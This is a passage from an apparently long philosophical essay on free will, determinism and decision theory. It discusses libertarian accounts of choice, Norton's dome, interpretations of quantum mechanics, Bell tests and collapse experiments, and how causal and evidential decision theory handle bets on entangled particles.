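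Critics find it irrational to try to make two incompatible choices at the same time. They also point out that the man is responsible for the broken table only if he was free when he hit it. Kane therefore needs to explain what makes Alice's efforts free. He says her earlier free choices shaped them, but this can't explain her first free choice.

Agent-causal theorists instead say that Alice herself causes her decision. On their view, the cause is a person who persists through time, and it doesn't reduce to events such as her wanting to avoid embarrassment. No earlier event determines whether she will cause a decision to lie or to tell the truth. On some versions, including one that Randolph Clarke developed, her reasons also help cause the decision without determining it.

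The replay argument applies here too, because Alice would cause different decisions in different replays and nothing beforehand would explain the difference. Agent-causal theorists answer that the difference isn't luck, because exercising free will consists in causing a decision. This is consistent, but it relies on a kind of causation that many philosophers find mysterious. Some recent defenders argue that all causes are things rather than events. That makes agents less exceptional, but an electron might then also be an undetermined cause of what it does. We would need something else, such as acting for a purpose, to explain why Alice is free and the electron isn't.

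Other libertarians spread the indeterminism across the deliberation or move it earlier. *Indeterminist Free Will* (McCall and Lowe 2005) describes Jane, who is deciding between holidays in Hawaii and Colorado. She weighs beaches, scenery and cost, and the weights she gives them would vary slightly if she deliberated again from the same starting point. In 1,000 replays, she might choose Hawaii 452 times and Colorado 548 times, with good reasons each time. McCall and Lowe conclude that none of these decisions is due to chance. A critic can still ask why the reasons for Hawaii outweighed those for Colorado in one replay but not in the next. Alfred Mele allows the indeterminism to affect only which considerations come to mind. The agent's judgement can then determine her decision.

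The theories therefore make different demands on what happens in the brain:

| | Where the indeterminism is | When only one choice remains possible |
|---|---|---|
| Kane | In the efforts that lead to certain difficult choices | When the agent makes the choice, though her settled character may determine later choices |
| Agent-causal theorists | In the agent's causing of her decision | When she causes it |
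| McCall and Lowe | Throughout the weighing of reasons | At the end of the deliberation |
| Mele | In which considerations come to mind | Possibly as soon as she judges which option is best |

Mele's proposal fits decision theory well in one respect, because the agent can reliably do what she judges best. But it doesn't give Ana an open choice after she makes that judgement. If she judges that she should keep her hand up, lowering it may already be physically impossible.

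Van Inwagen reaches a similar conclusion with a different argument in *Thinking about Free Will*. He argues that if the reasons for one option seem clearly and decisively stronger to an agent, she can't take the other. On this view, at most a small proportion of our choices are free, namely those where we deliberate and find no obvious answer. Ana has a decisive reason to keep her hand up, so she couldn't lower it even if determinism were false. If decision theory applied only to choices that are free in van Inwagen's sense, it couldn't advise her or anyone else who sees that one option is clearly better.

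## What physics can and cannot settle

Whether any of Ana's choices is open depends on the laws of nature, but physicists may be unable to find out whether those laws are deterministic. They test a theory by its predictions, and a deterministic theory can make the same predictions as an indeterministic one. This is a problem for the forum argument for an open future, which relies on the premise that the existence of real counterfactuals is an empirical question.

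### Determinism in classical physics

Newton's mechanics is the usual example of a deterministic theory, but philosophers dispute whether it is one. In 2003, John Norton described a ball resting at the top of a dome with an unusual shape. If r is the distance along the surface from the top, the shape of the dome turns Newton's second law into this equation, in suitable units:

d²r/dt² = √r

The ball can stay at the top forever, with r = 0 at all times. But for any time T, it can also rest until T and then slide down:

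r(t) = (t − T)⁴ / 144 after time T

This solution obeys the equation at every moment, because differentiating it twice gives (t − T)²/12, which is √r. Nothing in the ball's past determines when it starts to move or in which direction. The laws give no probabilities for the different times, so this isn't chance in the usual sense.

Critics reply that Norton's dome is too sharply curved at the top. Newton's equations of motion have only one solution if the force doesn't change too abruptly from place to place, and the dome violates that condition. Whether Newtonian mechanics is deterministic therefore depends on whether we count the condition as part of the theory. No experiment could decide this, because real surfaces are made of atoms, so nobody can build the dome.

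Flavio Del Santo and Nicolas Gisin raised a different doubt in 2019. Classical physics describes a particle's position with a real number, which usually has infinitely many digits. They argue that a finite region of space can't contain infinite information. In their alternative, only the first digits are definite at any time, and each later digit has a propensity to take one value or another when it becomes definite.

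The later digits matter in chaotic systems. Suppose we write a particle's position between 0 and 1 in binary, and the system doubles it at each step and drops any whole number, so that 0.1011 becomes 0.011. Each step moves the digits one place to the left. After 50 steps, the original 51st digit comes first and determines whether the particle is in the left or the right half. If only the first 50 digits were settled at the start, the particle could have ended up in either half.

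Nobody can measure infinitely many digits, so the two versions of classical physics predict the same observations. A determinist can object that the digits depend on our choice of units, since any length is exactly 1 in some unit. This may be a good objection, but it is not based on an experimental result.

### Five interpretations of quantum mechanics

Classical physics fails for atoms anyway, so the question is what quantum mechanics implies. Physicists describe a quantum system with a wave function, which changes according to Schrödinger's equation. This equation is deterministic. Suppose a device measures an atom and shows "up" or "down" with equal probability. If the equation applied to the device as well, the device would end up in a superposition, a combined state that includes both results. Nobody ever sees this, and interpretations of quantum mechanics explain why in different ways:

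| Interpretation | What happens in a measurement | Are the laws deterministic? | Can one history continue in several ways? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Collapse theories | The wave function changes at random to one result, without needing an observer | No | Yes |
| Copenhagen | The measurement gives one result, and the wave function gives only its probability | Usually taken not to be | Yes, if the probabilities describe the world and not just our information |
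| Bohmian mechanics | A wave guides particles that always have exact positions | Yes | No |
| Many worlds | Both results occur, in different branches | Yes | Not the whole universe, but an observer has several successors |
| Superdeterminism | Hidden facts settle the result and are correlated with what the experimenter chooses to measure | Yes | No |

Physicists don't agree on which interpretation of quantum mechanics is right. In 2025, *Nature* emailed more than 15,000 researchers and received over 1,100 responses. According to Scientific American's *Physicists Can’t Agree on What Quantum Mechanics Says about Reality*, which reprints the results, 36 per cent favoured the Copenhagen interpretation and 17 per cent chose views on which the theory describes only our knowledge. Another 15 per cent favoured many worlds, 7 per cent Bohmian mechanics and 4 per cent collapse theories. Only 24 per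 cent thought their favoured interpretation was correct, as opposed to adequate or useful.

These figures don't measure support for determinism. Of those who favoured Copenhagen, 63 per cent thought the wave function was just information about the probabilities of results, a view that leaves open what produces the results. Copenhagen was also less popular among people who had researched the foundations or philosophy of quantum physics, of whom 20 per cent chose it.

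### Whether branches are real alternatives

Many worlds is hard to classify. Suppose Ana decides to keep her hand up if the device shows "up" and lower it if the device shows "down". According to many worlds, she does both, in branches that no longer noticeably affect each other. The past and the laws still allow only one continuation for the universe as a whole.

A real counterfactual is something that could have happened *instead*. Another branch happens as well, so it isn't a real counterfactual, although someone in the forum debate argues that it is more real than what people usually mean by one, because it exists. Ana also doesn't choose between the branches. Once she has agreed to follow the device, physics gives each result half the total weight.

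The philosopher Alastair Wilson proposes that possibilities are branches. On his view, Ana could have lowered her hand if someone exactly like her up to that moment does so in another branch. He prefers a version in which branches never share a past but are exactly alike until they differ. This resembles Ahmed's picture of roads that were separate all along.

Without the device, Ana keeps her hand up in nearly all branches by weight, because she has a strong reason to. In a few, some rare quantum event in her nerves presumably lowers it. These branches are like the worlds Lewis reached by a small miracle, except that no law is broken. However, they may be a poor guide to what would happen if she decided to lower her hand. If her arm dropped by accident, she might be startled and raise it again before the teller arrived.

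For ordinary gambles, the many-worlds interpretation makes little difference. If Ana's friend uses a quantum device as his coin, she wins $30 with half the weight and loses $10 with the other half, and the weighted average is still $10. David Deutsch and David Wallace have argued that a rational agent must use the weights this way. But to apply them, Ana has to suppose that she accepts the bet, and saying that the coin lands both ways doesn't explain what she is supposing.

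### Bell's theorem

In 1964, the physicist John Bell proved that a large class of theories can't match all the predictions of quantum mechanics. In *Causation, decision theory, and Bell's theorem*, Cavalcanti (2009) explains the result with sealed boxes. A player in Amsterdam and an assistant in Brisbane each have a row of boxes, and each box in one row is paired with a box in the other. Every box has a red button and a green button. Pressing either button releases a marble of that colour marked +1 or −1, and the box then stops working.

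Suppose each box already contains one red and one green marble. Call the numbers on the red and green Amsterdam marbles R and G, and those on the Brisbane marbles r and g. For each pair of boxes, define:

F = Rr + Rg + Gr − Gg

We can rewrite this as:

F = R(r + g) + G(r − g)

If the two Brisbane marbles have the same number, the second bracket is 0 and the first is +2 or −2. If they have different numbers, the first bracket is 0 and the second is +2 or −2. F is therefore always +2 or −2, so its average over many boxes can't be more than 2.

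No one sees all four marbles from a pair of boxes. But if the buttons people press are independent of the numbers inside, the pairs where both press red are a fair sample of all the pairs, and the same is true of the other three combinations. We can estimate each of the four averages separately and combine them, and the result should still be at most 2, apart from sampling error.

Pairs of entangled particles, whose quantum states are linked, can exceed this bound. Choosing a button corresponds to choosing a setting for the measuring device. With the best settings, quantum mechanics predicts an average of about 0.707 for each of the first three products and −0.707 for the last. The combined value is then about 4 × 0.707, or 2.83 (exactly 2√2).

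Bas Hensen and colleagues tested this in Delft in 2015, using two electrons, each in a diamond, in laboratories 1.3 kilometres apart. Each electron emitted a photon, and a station between the laboratories combined the photons. A particular signal from the station's detectors showed that the electrons had become entangled, so the team could decide which trials to count without looking at the results. This avoided a problem with many earlier tests, in which detectors missed some particles and the ones they caught might have been unrepresentative. Random number generators chose each laboratory's setting so late that even a signal travelling at the speed of light could not carry it to the other laboratory before the measurement there was complete.

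In 245 trials, the value was 2.42, with an uncertainty of 0.20. If a theory of the kind Bell excluded were true, the probability of a result at least this far above the bound would be at most 3.9 per cent. That is only moderately strong evidence on its own, but in a test with photons in Vienna the same year, Marissa Giustina and colleagues reported a corresponding probability of at most 3.74 × 10⁻³¹.

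These tests count against theories in which each result depends only on the setting in the same laboratory and the particles' shared history, whether by a deterministic rule or by chance. If a box printed its number at random when someone pressed a button, and the partner's button had no effect on the odds, the average would still be at most 2. So indeterminism alone doesn't explain the results, and the results don't rule out determinism. Bohmian mechanics is deterministic but allows a setting in one laboratory to affect a result in the other. Many worlds avoids the theorem because no measurement has just one result.

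### The assumption about settings

Bell's theorem also requires that the settings be independent of the particles' prior state. If λ stands for everything about that state that is relevant to the results, the assumption is:

P(λ | the settings) = P(λ)

The theorem fails if the marbles' numbers vary with the buttons people are going to press. Suppose the two green marbles have opposite numbers whenever both people will press green, and the marbles released have the same number for every other combination. The first three averages are then 1 and the last is −1, so the combined value is 4. A weaker correlation could produce exactly 2√2. Superdeterminists accept a correlation like this, which lets them explain the results without chance or faster-than-light influences.

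Some physicists use the name "free will" for the assumption that the measurement settings are unrelated to the particles' state. Cavalcanti avoids this name because it suggests that free will is incompatible with determinism. His caution is justified, because an ordinary determinist can accept the assumption. Even if the past determined both the settings and the particles' state, the two could be as unrelated as the last digit of a patient's phone number and her blood pressure.

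Most physicists find superdeterminism hard to believe, because experimenters can choose settings in so many ways. In 2018, a team used light from distant quasars to choose the settings, so any common cause of the settings and the particles' state would have had to act at least 7.8 billion years ago. An earlier cause remains possible if the whole universe has a common past. Critics also point out that the same kind of explanation could be used to dismiss the results of ordinary experiments. If a drug appears to work in a randomised trial, someone could always say that the random assignment happened to be correlated with which patients would recover anyway.

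*Contingent Free Choice* (2019) connects the assumption with decision theory. It proposes a deterministic theory in which, if the agent had chosen a different setting, facts elsewhere would have been different, including facts about the past. It also notes that causal decision theory (CDT) normally assumes that a choice affects nothing outside its future "light cone", the region a signal from the choice could reach without exceeding the speed of light. Dorr's account of counterfactuals also lets the past vary with the choice. But he expects the differences to be microscopic and irrelevant to the agent, whereas superdeterminists need them to be correlated with exactly what she will measure.

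If the settings in a Bell test are independent of the particles' state and nobody can send signals faster than light, nobody can predict every result in advance when the CHSH value reaches 2√2. In Bohmian mechanics, the particles' exact positions determine the results, but an experimenter who knew those positions could use them to send faster-than-light signals. So given these assumptions, some ignorance of the results is unavoidable even if determinism is true.

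### Looking for collapse

Collapse theories are easier to test than the other interpretations because they change Schrödinger's equation. In the original version by Ghirardi, Rimini and Weber, a single particle collapses about once in 10¹⁶ seconds, or roughly 300 million years. An object with 10²³ particles undergoes ten million collapses a second, which is why we don't see superpositions of tables. Most experiments test a later version called continuous spontaneous localisation, or CSL. It has two adjustable numbers, the rate of collapse and the distance over which a superposition must spread before collapse becomes effective. The values first proposed were about 10⁻¹⁶ per second and 10⁻⁷ metres.

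One way to look for collapse is to put larger and larger objects into superpositions. Pedalino, Ramírez-Galindo and colleagues (2025), in *Probing quantum mechanics using nanoparticle Schrödinger cats*, sent clusters of sodium atoms through three gratings made of laser light. The clusters contained more than 7,000 atoms and were about 8 nanometres across, yet each was in a superposition of positions separated by more than ten times its width. They produced an interference pattern whose strength varied with the power of the middle laser as quantum mechanics predicts, which classical paths could not explain.

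The experiment scored 15.5 on a logarithmic scale of how strongly a result restricts changes to Schrödinger's equation, a restriction ten times as strong as the previous record. Heavier clusters produced even clearer patterns, but the quantum and classical predictions for them were the same. To extend the test to particles of over a million daltons, about six times as heavy, the team would need to slow them from 160 to about 25 metres per second.

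Other researchers look for side effects of collapse. Random collapses should jostle particles slightly, which would make charged particles give off radiation. *Challenging Spontaneous Quantum Collapse with XENONnT* (Aprile, Aalbers and colleagues, 2025) reports a search for these X-rays in an underground dark matter detector containing 5.9 tonnes of liquid xenon. The data, from four months in 2021, improved the best limits on CSL by a factor of 100 and excluded the originally proposed values for the first time.

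However, this result applies to the version of CSL in which the noise that causes collapse is equally strong at all frequencies. Without its highest frequencies, the noise would produce no X-rays. *Precision tests of nonlinear and stochastic modifications of quantum mechanics* (2026) notes that X-ray searches limit the collapse rate to about 3 × 10⁻¹⁷ per second, but that a theorist can easily evade this limit by removing those frequencies. The best limit that survives this change, from a tiny vibrating beam at very low temperature, is about 2 × 10⁻¹⁰ per second. That is two million times the original estimate, so a wide range of collapse rates is still possible.

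Several groups are trying to close that gap or test other parts of the theory:

- *Improved bounds on collapse models from rotational noise of LISA Pathfinder* (2025) uses the tiny rotations of objects inside a spacecraft. These restrict collapse over large distances more tightly than the objects' back-and-forth motion did.
- *A High-Contrast Bragg Atom Interferometer for Testing Continuous Spontaneous Localization* (2026) reports a much looser limit, 1.27 × 10⁻⁵ per second, from interference between atoms. It applies to collapse distances between a thousandth of a millimetre and 0.3 millimetres.
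- *Testing Spontaneous Collapse Models with Coulomb Mediated Squeezing* (2026) proposes an experiment with two cooled, electrically charged spheres. If they became entangled quickly enough, the rate would have to be below 1.7 × 10⁻¹² per second for noise of equal strength at all frequencies.

Lajos Diósi and Roger Penrose proposed a different theory, in which gravity causes collapse. An underground experiment at Gran Sasso in Italy ruled out its simplest version in 2021, and the xenon detector has since tightened the limits by a factor of five. Whether the theory as a whole has been ruled out is still under discussion, as the title of *Did the Gran Sasso Experiment Rule Out the Diósi-Penrose Theory?* (2026) shows.

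A clear sign of collapse would be the best evidence yet for indeterministic laws, though not conclusive, because someone could suggest a hidden deterministic source for the noise. Failing to find collapse would be less informative about determinism, because it would rule out one indeterministic interpretation after another, but not Copenhagen or the deterministic interpretations. In *Nature*'s survey, 58 per cent of respondents said that experiments would help to decide between interpretations. Shortly before the survey, some physicists had argued that the speed of particles tunnelling through a barrier conflicts with Bohmian mechanics. Its defenders dispute this, since the theory is designed to give the same statistics as standard quantum mechanics.

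### Chance in the brain

Even if some laws are chancy, Ana's choice is open only if some undetermined event could affect whether her hand goes down. Some libertarians also require that event to occur at a particular stage of her deliberation.

The brain is noisy. A nerve signal often fails to release any chemical at the junction with the next cell, and the channels that let charged particles into a cell open and close irregularly. Much of this noise comes from heat jostling molecules. It is unpredictable in practice, but whether it is undetermined depends on the interpretation of quantum mechanics. In Bohmian mechanics, for example, the exact positions of particles determine all of it.

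In 2000, Max Tegmark calculated that superpositions in nerve cells would last at most about 10⁻¹³ seconds before their surroundings disrupted them, while brain processes take a thousandth of a second or more. This is a problem for the view that the brain works like a quantum computer. It doesn't rule out chance, because a single undetermined event could tip a cell that is close to firing, and chaos could amplify the difference. But nobody has shown that this ever changes what someone chooses, and the effect would be most likely in close decisions, unlike Ana's.

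Experimenters can't replay a choice to test whether it was determined. If Ana votes differently on two similar occasions, her brain was in a different state each time, so her behaviour is consistent with deterministic laws. Even if her brain had been in the same state both times, her different votes would refute determinism only if everything else that could affect her had also been the same.

Scott Aaronson separates unpredictability from chance in *The Ghost in the Quantum Turing Machine* (2013). Several writers, including Kane, have speculated that randomness from quantum collapse could provide all the scope that free will needs, but Aaronson agrees with critics that a merely random event isn't free in any meaningful sense. A radioactive atom decays at random, with probabilities we can predict, and that doesn't make it free. He is more interested in "Knightian uncertainty", named after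 the economist Frank Knight, in which nobody can assign a well-founded probability.

Aaronson speculates that such uncertainty could come from the early universe. Some particles may still be in quantum states that date from then. Nobody could have measured these states without disturbing them, and no known law gives their probabilities. If the brain amplified them into actions, nobody could predict a person's choices even statistically. Nobody could copy her brain perfectly to see what she would do, either, because quantum mechanics doesn't allow exact copying of an unknown state. The proposal is partly testable, since it would be wrong if someone built a machine that could scan people harmlessly and give accurate probabilities for everything they did.

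A choice could be unpredictable to everyone without an open future, because the laws could be deterministic and the uncertainty could be only about the starting state. Aaronson suggests that we could then regard the choice as helping to settle what the starting state was, which is close to Dorr's view. But Ana can deliberate as long as she doesn't know what she will do, even if someone else could predict it.

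Unpredictability of this kind wouldn't make Newcomb's problem irrelevant either, because evidential decision theory (EDT) and CDT can disagree even about someone whose choices are mostly unpredictable. In *Do the EPR Correlations Pose a Problem for Causal Decision Theory?*, Koberinski, Dunlap and Harper describe a version in which a personality test makes the prediction. The closed box holds $1,000 or nothing, and the open box holds $50. If the test is right only 60 per cent of the time for both one-boxers and two-boxers, the expected value under EDT is $600 for one-boxing and 0.4 × $1,050 + 0.6 × $50 = $450 for two-boxing. EDT therefore recommends one-boxing, while CDT still recommends two-boxing.

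### Betting on entangled particles

The disagreement about how to explain Bell tests may affect what CDT recommends. Suppose the player in Amsterdam has many marble boxes. She can leave with $1,000 or play a game that pays $1,000,000 if the combined value is above 2.8 and nothing otherwise. The boxes contain measuring devices and entangled particles, so she should expect a value of about 2.83 and a near-certain win. Under EDT, she should play.

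Cavalcanti argues that CDT might tell her to refuse. If she thinks the numbers are already in the boxes, she can't affect them by pressing buttons. She must therefore give them the same probabilities whichever buttons she considers, and on that basis the value can't exceed 2 except by luck. According to Cavalcanti, the advice depends on how she explains the correlations:

| Explanation | The value she should expect under CDT | CDT's advice |
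|---|---|---|
| The correlations have no causal explanation | At most 2 | Refuse |
| One setting affects the distant result | About 2.83 | Play |
| Superdeterminism | At most 2 | Refuse |
| The settings affect the particles' past | About 2.83 | Play |

He adds that she can't be certain which explanation is right. If she gives probability ε to the explanations that imply a bound of 2, she should expect at most 2ε + 2.83(1 − ε). This is below 2.83 even if ε is tiny, so he thinks the host can always set the winning line where she will refuse to play.

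That last step is mistaken. If ε is 0.1, the expected value is about 2.75, below the line of 2.8. But she is 90 per cent confident in explanations on which she will almost certainly win, so playing is worth about $900,000 under CDT. The host could exploit her doubts by changing the prices instead. If he charged 95 cents for a bet that paid $1 if the result was above the line, she would value the bet at 90 cents and refuse it, even though she expected to win.

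In *Causal Decision Theory and EPR correlations*, Ahmed and Caulton (2014) raise a different objection, that Cavalcanti treats the assistant's choices in Brisbane as if they were the player's own. They offer another case, based on a thought experiment that grew out of a 1935 paper by Einstein, Podolsky and Rosen (EPR). Two devices, each with three settings, receive entangled particles. The results always match when the devices are on the same setting, but only 25 per cent of the time when the settings differ.

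The second figure is surprising. Suppose each pair of particles carries instructions for all three settings, such as "yes, yes, no". With only two possible results, at least two of the three instructions must be the same. The results should then match at least a third of the time on average when people choose different settings at random.

In *Betting on collapse (EDC, ch.6)*, Schwarz describes a bet in which the agent first chooses one of the three pairs of different settings. She can then bet that the results will match, which pays $2 if she is right, or that they will differ, which pays $1 if she is right. The expected payoff is 0.25 × $2 = $0.50 for betting on a match and 0.75 × $1 = $0.75 for betting on a difference, so she should bet that the results will differ.

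Now suppose she thinks the particles carry instructions and gives these the same probabilities whichever settings she considers. The probabilities of a match for the three pairs of settings must add up to at least 1. If the lowest is m, the other two add up to at least 1 − m, so one of them is at least (1 − m)/2. A bet that the results will match at that pair is worth at least $2 × (1 − m)/2, or 1 − m dollars. No bet that the results will differ can be worth more than that. CDT therefore always approves of some bet on a match, even though she expects it to lose money on average.

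Ahmed and Caulton claim that, under three of the eight explanations of the quantum correlations they consider, causal decision theory conflicts with evidential decision theory and the quantum statistics. All three leave some of the correlations without a cause. Ahmed and Caulton extend the argument to anyone who gives one of these three explanations any credence, but concede that no version of many worlds leads to the conflict.

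Suppose there are no prior instructions, and the results are chancy but correlated. To create a conflict here, Ahmed and Caulton assume that if neither result affects the other, a causal decision theorist must treat their chances as independent. Schwarz points out that Bell refuted these assumptions about chance. Someone who uses Skyrms's formula can give a match the chance that quantum mechanics assigns, 25 per cent, and bet that the results will differ. On this view, a causal decision theorist should take into account the correlations between distant particles, whether or not we call them causal.

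Ahmed and Caulton reply that the chances relevant to causal decision theory (CDT) may vary from one trial to the next and needn't equal long-run frequencies. Koberinski and colleagues answer that Bell's theorem already allows for this, because if the chances in every trial satisfy Bell's bound, so does their average. The observed frequencies can exceed the bound only if the chances vary with the measurement settings.

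Superdeterminists accept that kind of variation, so their case is harder for CDT. Koberinski and colleagues reply that another theorem rules out hidden instructions that are the same whatever anyone measures. But this bet needs instructions for only three settings, and those instructions can reproduce the statistics if they are correlated with the settings the agent will choose. Her choice of settings is then evidence about the particles' earlier state but doesn't affect it. The bet is therefore a version of Newcomb's problem, and a committed two-boxer has the same reason to bet on a match as to take the extra $1,000.

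Selective CDT would help if the particles' earlier state and the laws guaranteed which settings she would choose. When she considered a pair of settings, she would ignore every earlier state that ruled it out and then expect the results to differ 75 per cent of the time. But if the earlier state only made some settings more likely, she would have no outcomes that violate the laws to ignore, so Selective CDT would give the same advice as ordinary CDT.
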